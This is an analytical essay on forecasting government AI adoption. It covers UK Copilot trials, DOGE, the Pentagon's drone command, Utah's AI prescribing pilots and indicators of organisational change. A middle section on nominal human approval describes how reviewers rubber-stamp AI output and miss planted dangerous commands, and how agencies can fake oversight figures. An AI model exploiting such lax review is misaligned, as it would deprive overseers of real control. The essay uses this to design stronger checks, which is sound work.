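We don't have a list of what DOGE automated, and the fall in staff is a poor substitute, because staff numbers can fall whether or not software takes over the work. Suppose an office with 100 caseworkers decides 10,000 claims a month, then loses 20 caseworkers and gives the rest an AI assistant. The payroll falls by the same amount however many claims the office then decides. If the other 80 still decide 10,000, and claimants win no more appeals than before, the software has probably taken over some of the work. If they decide 8,000, the queue grows by 2,000 claims a month, and the government has cut a service without automating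 it.

An audit or a court judgment could settle which of these happened in a particular agency, though judgments about software can come late, as they did with Robodebt. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the central guidance on AI does not fully address privacy, including the handling of sensitive data. That finding is about the guidance and does not settle whether any DOGE system worked or was lawful. DOGE shows that a determined administration can cut staff quickly, but the inventories cannot show whether it automated much.

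### Office assistants in Britain

British departments have studied a more ordinary kind of AI more carefully. From October to December 2024, the government gave 20,000 employees of 12 organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. It drafts emails, summarises meetings and searches for documents.

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports that staff saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 13 working days a year. Staff estimated their savings in a survey by choosing a range, from under five minutes to more than an hour, and analysts used the midpoint of each range to calculate the average. In the survey, 17% reported no clear saving, and 82% did not want to go back to working without the assistant.

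However, only 7,115 of the 20,000 replied, and they were probably keener than the rest. Only 2% of them had never used the assistant, while about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous month. If everyone who did not reply had saved nothing, the average saving would be about nine minutes, but that assumption is too pessimistic.

The Department for Business and Trade took part in the same trial and did its own evaluation. It gave about 70% of its 1,000 licences to volunteers and the rest to a random sample of its staff. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) is based mainly on 300 diaries, in which staff recorded every task they did with Copilot for a week, how long each one took, and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. If someone spent 20 minutes on a draft that they did not use, or on a task they took on only because they had Copilot, the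 analysts counted it as 20 minutes lost.

After this correction, Copilot still saved a little time on most tasks, with the largest savings on writing. Scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot. The evaluation found no evidence that the time saved had improved productivity. Colleagues without a licence had not noticed any improvement either, but the evaluators spoke to only six of them, too few to show that nothing had improved.

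Microsoft's usage figures for the department suggest that the cross-government estimate is too high for a typical user. On an average working day, about 30% of licence holders used Copilot, and the average user took 1.14 actions a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes to reach the estimated saving of 26 minutes a day. A summary of a long meeting might save that much, but an email probably would not.

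The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs Britain's benefits system, used a better design. Its report, *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compares 1,716 staff who had licences with 2,535 who did not. After allowing for differences in grade, type of job and attitude to AI, the analysts estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day across eight routine tasks. They point out several weaknesses. Staff got licences by volunteering or through a colleague's nomination, nobody measured their work before the trial, and all the times are the staff's own estimates.

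| Trial | Licences | Evidence | Non-users for comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-government | 20,000 | 7,115 survey replies | None | 26 minutes a day |
| Work and Pensions | 3,549 | Surveys of users and non-users | 2,535, not randomised | 19 minutes a day |
| Business and Trade | 1,000 | 300 diaries, plus interviews and observed tasks | Six interviewed, five observed | Small savings on most tasks, no evidence of higher productivity |

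Staff can be wrong about how much time they save, as the police trial of AI report writing in Manchester, New Hampshire, suggested. None of the three British evaluations checked staff's estimates against computer records of how long their work took, so the true saving could be well below 19 minutes.

Even a real time saving might not benefit the public. Users at Work and Pensions said they spent the time they saved on work such as project delivery, planning and support for senior leaders. The department's trial gave no licences to front-line staff, such as those in Jobcentres, so it could not have shown shorter waits for claimants. At Business and Trade, a user with dyslexia said that Copilot gave them the confidence to do a wider range of tasks, but added, "It's not revolutionary, it's not going to change how I do my work".

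### The Pentagon's chatbots and its new command

General chatbots have reached the US military too, but the Defense Department's exemption from the inventories makes their spread hard to measure. Brookings mentions newspaper reports that the department used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with Palantir, during the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. If the reports are right, the military has used a general model during some of its most sensitive work. They do not establish what officers asked Claude or whether its answers changed a decision.

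Changes to the organisation chart are easier to see. On 30 September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) describes it as the military's 12th combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. Each service will also set up its own component command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026). *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (Scanlon, 2026) cites a memo of 1 October that creates the army's, called the Army Futures and Autonomous Systems Command.

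The Pentagon has set a fast schedule for its Autonomous Warfare Command. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reports obtaining a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command to start operating, a year and a day after it was announced. The services were to receive instructions on new career fields for robotics by 4 December 2026. Talks with Congress about the command's powers, including the power to buy equipment, are due by the end of that month, and the Pentagon plans to nominate a commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, if Congress does not pass a law, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

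The new headquarters could end up decoupled from the services' daily work, depending largely on what the services give up. Generals and admirals who control drone budgets have the same reason to resist that Lowell's detectives had, and they have more influence. The new career fields may matter more than the headquarters because they would change the work that recruits train for.

The command's name also overstates its connection to AI. Its main purpose is to get cheap drones and other unmanned systems into use in large numbers, and people can fly drones remotely. Having many more drones changes how a military fights, but software takes over a decision only if it chooses the target or the moment to fire.

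### Utah lets software prescribe

In Utah, the legal authority to make decisions is starting to move from people to AI. American state and federal laws allow only licensed professionals to prescribe medicines. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can waive a state rule for one company and one product. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency that regulates the profession must also agree, and that a waiver lasts at most 12 months, with up to two extensions.

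The first medical pilot began in January 2026 with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions for chronic conditions that a doctor is already treating. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls it the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions.

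In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the pilot only after the system was live, and asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that each renewal is a fresh clinical decision, because the patient may need a different dose or have developed side effects. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), sent a day later, refused, noting that a doctor was still approving every renewal and that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before the launch. The protest may still have had some effect, since the board now has a working group that discusses new proposals with the office, and the state has tightened Doctronic's terms. At first, doctors could stop approving renewals in advance after 250 prescriptions in total. The threshold is now 250 for each group of medicines, and the office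 must still approve the change. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), doctors were still reviewing every renewal in July.

In October 2026 a second company, Nolla Health, went further and began issuing first prescriptions, for acne. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, gives the price as $4.99 a month and up. A patient fills in a questionnaire and scans their face with a phone, and the software chooses from a short list of approved creams and gels. It cannot treat children, pregnant women or people with severe acne. Doctors' supervision loosens in stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out:

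1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly, and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, as well as every case that involved a side effect or that the software referred to a person.

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives different review intervals, but the state's account matches the list. To move up a stage, the software must agree with the doctors in at least 95% of cases and cause no serious harm, and the state must approve in writing. The first two stages last at least four and eight weeks, so the software could reach the third in late December 2026. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

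A few hundred cases are enough to tell whether the software usually agrees with doctors, but too few to detect rare harm. If the treatment seriously harmed six patients in every 1,000, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no harm among 500. A rate that high is unlikely for acne creams, which is a good reason to start with them, but the same test would be too weak for a riskier drug. The monthly sample has a similar limit. If the software issued 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 1% of them were wrong, a 10% sample would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing every mistake.

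A licensed doctor's name stays on every prescription, patients can still sue, and the company must have insurance or cover claims itself. But by the third stage, the named doctor will not have looked at most of the cases. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, objects to pilots in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". In practice, the software and the people who wrote its rules would control routine cases, as happened with Dutch student grants. Unlike the government behind Robodebt, Utah waived its own rule beforehand, published the agreement and set an end date.

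The pilots' legal basis is still uncertain. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own laws but not federal ones, and asked whether Nolla's software is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. Utah says its agreements affect only state rules and do not interfere with the agency. If a federal regulator or court disagreed, the pilots could end even if the software had made no mistakes. Still, Texas and Wyoming have also waived rules for AI, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

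### Other governments

American and British evidence may not apply to governments with different laws, records and staff. *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (Castro, 2026) reports a survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, including India, Brazil, South Africa, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. The index rates governments on how enthusiastic their staff are about AI, how confident they feel using it, whether they have approved tools and training, and how far AI is part of their daily work. Google, which sells AI to governments, sponsored the index.

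Only the rating for daily work comes close to measuring change, and it too depends on what staff say. A country could do well on the index because its officials like AI and have had training in it, while its citizens wait as long as ever for a pension. The survey averages about 330 people per country, too few to show much about any one agency. An independent study of processing times and appeals in one Indian or Brazilian benefits office would be more useful to a forecaster there than the whole index. Without one, the forecaster has to rely on American and British cases and should give a wider range of probabilities.

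### Which cases look like absorption

The British office assistants come closest to absorption. Staff wrote the same kinds of emails and reports somewhat faster, the same people made the decisions, and nobody found a change in service. But the trials used models from 2024, so they are poor evidence about agents that can carry a case from start to finish. They also lasted only three to six months, which is too short to rule out slow reorganisation.

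Most of the American inventory cannot be classified, because well over half of the uses with a known status were not yet in full operation and the lists do not record who makes the decisions. DOGE changed staffing, which counts as a shift in power by Colton's test, but the administration could have made those cuts without AI. The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, but it would be a real reorganisation if the services handed over money and people.

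Utah looks least like absorption. If Nolla's software reaches the third stage, it will issue prescriptions that no doctor has seen, less than four years after the legislature created the office that allows it. But the pilot covers only mild and moderate acne, and a private company does the prescribing, so the state has changed who may prescribe without changing how its own offices work. The waivers are also temporary. Utah's AI office reports to the legislature every year and recommends changes to the law. A law that let software prescribe permanently would be much stronger evidence of transformation than another pilot.

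## Choosing indicators that separate the patterns

A good indicator is a measurable sign that is much more likely under one pattern than under the others. Governments run AI pilots under all three patterns, but legislatures rarely pass a permanent law on AI prescribing while nothing else is changing, so such a law would be a better indicator than a pilot.

A forecaster can measure how well an indicator separates fast transformation from absorption by dividing its probability under the first pattern by its probability under the second. Suppose an agency's AI licences double within two years in 95% of fast transformations and 90% of absorptions (all figures here are invented). The ratio is about 1.06, so learning that licences have doubled should barely change the forecast. Suppose also that after two years software closes at least a fifth of cases without a person's decision in 60% of fast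 transformations and 3% of absorptions. That ratio is 20, and learning this would change most people's minds.

An indicator that separates one pair of patterns may not separate another. Slow reorganisation would not lead to software closing a fifth of cases within two years, so this indicator would not help a forecaster tell slow reorganisation from absorption.

### Writing down rival predictions

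Willis and colleagues set out what each of their two theories predicted about CompStat before describing what they had seen. Both theories predicted that a department would announce a mission to fight crime, so the announcements in Lowell, Minneapolis and Newark were not evidence for one over the other. The theories differed on whether officers and money would then move to where crime was highest.

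The researchers tested in the same way the objection that the three departments had simply run CompStat badly. If so, results should have varied a good deal, with some departments doing well. They found little variation, either among the three or during short visits to 16 other police agencies.

Their predictions and findings appeared in the same article, so readers cannot check which came first. A forecaster can remove that doubt by dating the predictions and giving a copy to a colleague before any figures arrive. Otherwise, almost any figure can be interpreted to match what the forecaster expected. If a benefits office loses 5% of its caseworkers, someone who expects transformation will see the start of it, and a sceptic will see ordinary turnover.

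### Measures that rise under every pattern

Licence counts, use-case counts and self-reported minutes saved are popular because agencies can produce them easily. All three usually rise whether an agency is absorbing AI or rebuilding itself around it. Use-case counts also rise when reporting rules change, as in the American inventories.

Self-reported time savings can be wrong even when staff are sincere. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) describe a randomised trial with eight staff who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. An AI tool suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions for claimants and employers. The staff worked on old claims, with the tool in some weeks and without it in others. All eight called it useful, and half thought it saved time. The measured saving was four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily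 be due to chance. Reviewers who did not know which questionnaires involved AI showed no overall preference for those that did.

The trial also shows why a comparison with the past can mislead. Reviewers preferred questions written by the AI alone to Colorado's original questions in 54% of comparisons and preferred the originals in 31%. An agency could have announced that as a success, but reviewers also preferred the questions staff wrote without AI during the trial to the originals, by 56% to 26%. Those staff may have been better than average, or may have taken more care because they were in a trial and had no queue of claims waiting.

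Some claims of success come before the system is in use. In September 2025, NASCIO (2025), the association of American states' chief information officers, published Nevada's claim that an AI tool for unemployment appeals had cut response times by up to 75%. Six months later, AP (2026) reported that Nevada was only starting to roll out the tool, which it had delayed because the accuracy was lower than the state wanted.

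Popular measures are more useful when they are low. If an agency has hardly any AI licences in 2030, fast transformation by 2031 is very unlikely.

### Ten indicators

The predictions in this table are for an agency about five years after it adopts advanced AI.

| Indicator | Source and frequency | Absorption | Slow reorganisation | Fast transformation | How an agency can fake it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
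| Procedural steps abolished | Procedure manuals, at each revision | Software joins the old steps | A few steps go | Whole stages go | Delete a step that staff still carry out |
| Cases closed with no human decision | Case records, monthly | Almost none | A few points more each year | Most routine cases | Make someone click on every case |
| Reviewers' changes and time per case | Review logs, monthly | Both stay near their starting level | Both drift down over years | Both collapse within a year or two | Set a minimum time on screen |
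| Staff mix and management layers | Payroll and organisation charts, yearly | Same jobs and grades | New specialists replace some people who retire | Far fewer caseworkers, more people who write rules or hear appeals | Rename posts or use contractors |
| Spending moved from pay to computing | Accounts, yearly | Computing costs come on top of pay | Computing's share creeps up | Pay falls as computing rises | Book contractors' wages as computing |
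| Laws delegating authority | Statutes and regulations, irregular | General strategies only | Small amendments | A law lets the software's result stand | Pass a law that nobody uses |
| Backlogs, and cases closed against cases received | Official statistics, monthly or quarterly | Follow demand and staffing | Improve slowly, if at all | Often fall sharply without more staff | Reject claims hastily or restart the clock |
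| Appeals upheld | Tribunal statistics, quarterly | Little change | Little change at first | A clear move in either direction | Settle weak cases before a hearing |
| Unofficial use by staff | Anonymous surveys, yearly | Continues for drafting and looking things up | Managers gradually write it into the job | Falls as official systems take over the task | Threaten users, so that they deny it |
| Programmes withdrawn | Audits, court rulings and contract notices, irregular | Work continues almost as before | A successor replaces the programme | Withdrawal disrupts the service | Rename the programme |

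Unofficial use is the weakest indicator, because a fall could also mean that staff have lost interest. The absence of a new law is weaker evidence than its presence, because an agency can transform itself without one, as Robodebt showed. When agencies withdraw AI programmes, the disruption this causes matters more than the number withdrawn. If an agency works normally after switching off an AI system, the system had probably not changed much.

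A backlog is hard to interpret by itself, as the case of the US Department of Veterans Affairs shows. MeriTalk reports that the department's average time to process a disability claim fell from 141.5 days to 80.7 in about a year, and that officials credit automation. This is plausible, because a former official told The War Horse, a news organisation that covers the military, that gathering and digesting evidence used to take about 86% of the time a claim was pending, and the department's software now finds key evidence and summarises it for the person who decides.

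The department also says that its accuracy has reached 94.02%, the highest 12-month figure in two years. But Hogan (2026), in *As the VA leans on automation, errors in veterans’ claims soar*, reports employees' complaints that the software makes mistakes that can delay or deny benefits. If accuracy has held up, the department has greatly improved a service within a few years, which could count as fast transformation even though people still decide the claims. If accuracy has fallen, some of the added speed has harmed veterans, who may have to appeal. Figures on appeals, sorted by the date of the original decision, would help show whether accuracy has held up.

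VA officials say AI will not replace the people who process claims (Robles, 2026). Government Executive (2026) reports that the proposed budget for fiscal year 2027 included $130 million for automation and AI in claims processing. A larger computing budget fits all three patterns, so a forecaster would also need to know whether payroll falls at the same time.

### When human approval is only nominal

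An agency can truthfully report that software closes no cases by itself if a person clicks "approve" on each one. But if that person approves nearly everything in seconds, the software is making the decisions, although the procedure looks unchanged. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) similarly argues that banks' AI agents have more autonomy than policy says when approval is a formality.

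Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has found this happening in recruitment. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it examined thought their software only supported decisions, but the evidence pointed to fully automated ones. In one case study, software rates job applicants red, amber or green. The manager has been trained to review everyone but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as automated decisions. Review can be real for one group and nominal for another, so a benefits office should report reviewers' behaviour separately for claims the software recommends paying and those it recommends refusing.

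Surveys are unlikely to reveal this. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its output. It also notes that many organisations call their systems "decision support", and infers that fully automated decisions are rare because people are still involved. The ICO's own findings on recruitment are a reason to doubt that inference.

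#### How carefully people review

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of its coding assistant's requests for permission to act. That figure alone shows little about how carefully users review requests, because most requests are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 testers to work with the assistant and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers blocked it. The share who did was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

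Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most human approvals with an automatic check, so it had a reason to emphasise how badly people do. The testers also had nothing at stake, and a caseworker deciding whether a family can pay its rent may check more carefully. The decline over a session is more worrying for a benefits office, where staff may approve similar cases all day. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners also described clicking through familiar requests when tired or short of time.

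Experiments in other fields found smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts made 560 assessments with AI advice. In 38 of them, about 7%, an expert abandoned a correct judgement for the AI's wrong one, and in 29 the AI corrected an expert's mistake. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the rate was higher among assessments where the AI was wrong. Time pressure did not change the 7%, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found rates of following wrong AI advice below 10% among both cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public.

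In both experiments, people made their own judgement before they saw the AI's. An official who opens a file with a recommendation already on the screen has no earlier judgement to defend, so the programming result may better reflect what happens in most offices. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when correcting them took extra work.

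People can also exercise real judgement when they review AI output. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, describes one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time, and others in which people often overrode the AI. In Colorado, staff used the AI's draft unedited 22% of the time and almost never threw it away. Reviewers preferred the edited drafts to the AI's originals. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment covering 4,681 cases in which teams of child protection workers could consult an algorithm for randomly chosen families. Children in those families later had fewer hospital stays for conditions linked to maltreatment, although the teams investigated no more families overall. The workers' judgement still added something, perhaps because they had their usual information as well as the algorithm's score.

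#### What to measure

The obvious measure is the override rate, the share of recommendations that reviewers change, but it depends on more than how carefully they review. British immigration officials use a tool that recommends which cases to pursue. According to Privacy International, a campaign group that has complained to the ICO about the tool, officials must explain in writing when they reject a recommendation but not when they accept one, which alone would lower the override rate. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) found that caseworkers placing people in housing programmes override recommendations more readily when places are open, so the rate can also fall because the programme is full.

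*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs the system sends to reviewers. If software sends people only the 10% of claims it classifies as difficult, their careful work on those claims is no evidence of how well the other 90% are handled.

Several checks together are harder to fool:

- Compare the time spent on each approval with the time needed to read the file. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests looking for officials who approve faster than they could possibly check, and for officials who never disagree with the system.
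- Plant some wrong recommendations and count how many reviewers catch, blocking each one before it affects a real claimant.
- Audit a sample of approvals, and ask reviewers to give reasons when they agree as well as when they disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends both.

A forecaster should conclude that authority has moved from reviewers to the software only when reviewers approve nearly everything, do it in seconds and miss most planted errors. Each sign alone has an innocent explanation, since good software leads to a high approval rate, simple cases take little time to review, and some planted errors are subtle.

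Even then, people may be overseeing the system in another way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users of AI agents approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agents more often. If an office's staff stop approving individual claims but regularly halt the system and correct its rules, they have kept some control.

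Nevada's unemployment appeals are a good place to watch for this change. Reviewing a hearing and writing the ruling took an employee about three hours on average, while the AI can produce a ruling within five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent. A state employee still conducts the hearing and checks the draft, and The Nevada Independent later reported that checking can add 10 to 30 minutes. If checking still takes that long in 2028, somebody is probably reading the rulings, but if it takes one minute, the AI is in effect writing them alone.

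### Early signs and late signs

Laws, procedure manuals and review times can change in the first year or two. Staff numbers take longer to change because public bodies often shrink by not replacing people who leave. Changes in appeals appear later still, since a claimant has to receive a decision, challenge it and wait for a hearing. The early changes leave time to revise a forecast, but agencies can easily reverse them. The later ones may not appear until a five-year forecast is nearly over.

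Until February 2026, British data protection law prohibited fully automated decisions that seriously affected people, with narrow exceptions. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* explains that the new rules allow most of these decisions if the organisation provides safeguards. This is an early sign, but a general permission makes fast transformation easier everywhere and so is weak evidence that any one agency will change. A law letting software decide claims for a named benefit would be much stronger evidence.

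The new rules may also make nominal approval more attractive. They apply only where no human is meaningfully involved, so an agency that keeps a person in the process, even for show, can claim the safeguards don't apply. The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is meant to prevent this. In every case, the reviewer must have the authority and training to change the decision, consider the relevant facts and act before the decision takes effect, so spot checks are not enough. By that standard, Utah's acne software would be making most of its prescriptions automatically once doctors review only a monthly sample.

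Slow reorganisation needs its own indicators, because its effects on speed, staff and spending may be too small to notice within five years. The history of police radio suggests recording who is allowed to refuse work. If someone had measured every five years what share of calls the precinct desks refused, their loss of authority might have been visible long before it was complete. A benefits office could record how often staff overrule the software's sorting of claims, and whether they are still allowed to.

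Recruitment and training are also useful indicators. Willis and colleagues argued that a police force truly built around CompStat would choose and train its managers for their skill in analysis, which would change the usual route to promotion. An office that still hires and promotes caseworkers by the criteria of 2026 has probably not reorganised. These measures should fluctuate around the same level under absorption, but move a little in the same direction each year under slow reorganisation.

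### Two years in an invented benefits office

Suppose a British office that pays housing benefit starts using an AI system in January 2027. The system reads each claim and recommends a decision, and a caseworker has to approve or change it. The office's figures for the first two years, all invented, look like this:

| Indicator | 2027 | 2028 | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI licences | 300 | 600 | Fits every pattern |
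| Minutes saved per day, by staff survey | 22 | 31 | Fits every pattern |
| Steps in the published procedure | 14 | 14 | Against fast transformation |
| Claims closed with no human decision | 0 | 0 | Against fast transformation, if the approvals are real |
| Recommendations approved unchanged | 81% | 97% | Better software or weaker review |
| Unchanged approvals made in under a minute | 5% | 64% | Fast transformation |
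| Median time per approval | 9 minutes | 40 seconds | Fast transformation |
| Planted errors caught | 31 of 50 | 7 of 50 | Fast transformation |
| Caseworkers | 240 | 232 | Ordinary turnover |
| Management layers | 5 | 5 | Against fast transformation, but early |
| Caseworkers' pay | £12.0m | £11.8m | Little change |
| Computing | £1.5m | £2.9m | Mostly extra spending, not a shift from pay |
| New laws on who decides | None | None | Weak evidence against fast transformation |
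| Claims received | 500,000 | 520,000 | Context for the backlog |
| Claims decided | 490,000 | 550,000 | Real increase, cause unclear |
| Claims waiting at the end of the year | 110,000 | 80,000 | Better service, if decisions are as good |
| Appeals that claimants won | 24% | 25% | Too early |
| Staff using unapproved AI | 34% | 11% | Weak evidence that the official system took over |
| Programmes withdrawn | None | None | No information yet |

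The review figures suggest that this is not absorption, although it looks like absorption on the organisation chart, in the procedure and in the official count of automated decisions. Better software could explain why caseworkers approved 97% of recommendations, but it would not explain why they caught 14% of the planted errors instead of 62%.

If the forecaster had decided beforehand to treat any approval of less than a minute as nominal, they would conclude that the software in effect decided about 62% of claims in 2028 (64% of 97%), whereas the official figure is zero.

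The extra output also seems to come from shorter reviews. Each caseworker decided about 2,040 claims in 2027 and 2,370 in 2028. At 1,600 working hours a year, the average time per claim fell from about 47 minutes to 40. The median review became more than eight minutes shorter, enough to account for the whole gain. Whether the shorter queue is an improvement therefore depends on how often the software was right. The number of successful appeals will not reflect the software's errors until claimants have challenged the 2028 decisions, and some people whom the office wrongly refused will never appeal.

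The office has probably changed who makes its decisions within two years, which meets the definition of fast transformation. The change may not last, because a court could find that the approvals were not meaningful and that the office had been making automated decisions without the required safeguards.

Managers may also have told caseworkers to hurry until the queue was shorter. The forecaster can test this explanation by writing down a prediction now. Once the backlog has gone, the median review should return to several minutes if the hurry was temporary, but stay under a minute if the software has taken over routine claims.

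### What governments would have to publish

No outsider could do this exercise for a real office today unless it released its review logs. Britain's register of government algorithms listed more than 100 systems in November 2025, but a description of a system does not show what its reviewers do. For each system that recommends or makes decisions about people, a government would need to publish:

- a permanent identifier, so that outsiders can follow the system from pilot to withdrawal
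- monthly numbers of decisions made with no person involved, approved unchanged, changed by a person, and made without the software, with grants and refusals counted separately
- the spread of review times and the results of tests with planted errors
- dated versions of the procedure, showing who may overrule the software
- staff numbers by type of work, including contractors, and spending on pay and computing
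- appeals by the date of the original decision and by whether software recommended it
- the date of any withdrawal and the reason for it

Much of this data should already exist. The ICO's draft guidance tells organisations to record how a person was involved in each decision, and in American unemployment insurance, state and federal teams audit a random sample of decisions every quarter. If publishing the figures led managers to punish caseworkers for short reviews, staff would leave files open while they did something else, and review times would become as unreliable as licence counts. Office-wide totals would reduce that pressure and be enough for a forecaster. The share of planted errors that reviewers catch is the hardest figure to fake, provided that they do not know which claims are tests.

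## Putting numbers on a forecast and updating it

In December 2026, a forecaster considers a question about Eastmere Police, an invented force of 2,000 officers. In 2031, will software close at least a fifth of the theft reports that Eastmere receives without a person deciding to close them? The forecaster will resolve the question using the force's answer to a public-records request, counting a refusal as a no. All the figures about Eastmere, including the probabilities, are illustrative.

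Eastmere does not have such software yet, but a tenth of comparable forces do. The forecaster assumes that Eastmere must buy it by the end of 2029 to have time to rearrange the work before 2031.

### How fast a tool spreads

New technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The logistic curve describes this pattern:

*p*(*t*) = *L* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

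Here *p*(*t*) is the share of adopters at time *t*, *L* is the final share, *t*₀ is the date when adoption reaches half of *L*, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. If everyone eventually adopts, the odds of adoption, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply by e^*k* every year. The odds are 1 to 9 at 10% adoption and 9 to 1 at 90%, which is 81 times higher. So *k* equals ln 81, or about 4.39, divided by the number of years adoption takes to rise from 10% to 90%.

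With CompStat's ten-year interval, *k* is about 0.44, and a tool at 10% adoption reaches about 29% three years later. With a three-year interval, it reaches 90% in the same time.

Those figures are shares of all forces, including the tenth that already have the tool, and Eastmere doesn't have it yet. Out of every 100 forces, 90 are in the same position. With a ten-year interval, about 19 of those 90 buy the tool by the end of 2029, so Eastmere's chance is 21%, not 29%.

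| 10–90% interval | *k* | Share of forces after three years | Chance for a force without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.44 | 29% | 21% |
| 8 years | 0.55 | 37% | 30% |
| 6 years | 0.73 | 50% | 44% |
| 4 years | 1.10 | 75% | 72% |
| 3 years | 1.46 | 90% | 89% |

### Which interval suits AI

Running the same formula backwards turns two measurements of adoption into an interval. *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* (Makridis) gives Gallup survey figures for American public employees, and Smart Cities Dive adds an earlier figure for frequent users. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) collects official statistics on firms in the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) covers large American companies, and Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) has more recent Gallup figures. The intervals below assume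 that everyone eventually adopts AI.

| Who uses AI | Change | Implied interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US public employees, at least a few times a year | 17% to 43%, mid-2023 to late 2025 | 8 years | Makridis |
| US public employees, several times a week or daily | 10% to 21%, 2023 to late 2025 | 13 years | Smart Cities Dive |
| OECD firms | 8.7% to 20.2%, 2023 to 2025 | 9 years | *The Agentic Economy* |
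| EU firms | 7.7% to 20.0%, 2021 to 2025 | 16 years | *The Agentic Economy* |
| EU firms, latest year only | 13.5% to 20.0%, 2024 to 2025 | 9 years | *The Agentic Economy* |
| S&P 500 firms, in production or deeply integrated | 5% to 21%, 2022 to 2025 | 8 years | *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* |
| US employees who say their organisation has adopted AI | 41% to 47%, first to second quarter of 2026 | 4½ years | Semafor |

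Most of these intervals are close to CompStat's ten years. The shortest comes from a single quarter of survey answers, so chance could explain much of it. The intervals also depend on the assumed final level of use. If only 60% of public employees ever use AI, the eight-year interval in the first row shrinks to about six.

Older series give much longer intervals. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) fits one logistic curve to nine years of surveys by the consulting firm McKinsey and another to the share of American job adverts that mention AI. The first has a *k* of 0.25, which implies an interval of about 18 years, and the second has a *k* of 0.13, which implies about 34 years. But the McKinsey series begins in 2017, before chatbots were common, and job adverts measure hiring rather than use.

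Other evidence suggests a shorter interval. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* cites a Gartner projection that AI agents will be part of 40% of business applications by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025, which would be an interval of under two years. The projection includes features that software companies add to their products, whether or not customers use them. Still, if the company that supplies Eastmere's records system added theft closing in a routine update, the force could have the tool almost immediately.

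Forecasters disagree about which of these figures to use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) explains that those who expect slow change compare AI with earlier technologies by how deeply organisations have built it into their work, while those who expect fast change point out that people have taken it up much faster than they took up electricity. For Eastmere, the fast figures are a better guide to when it will have the tool, and the slow ones to when its work will change.

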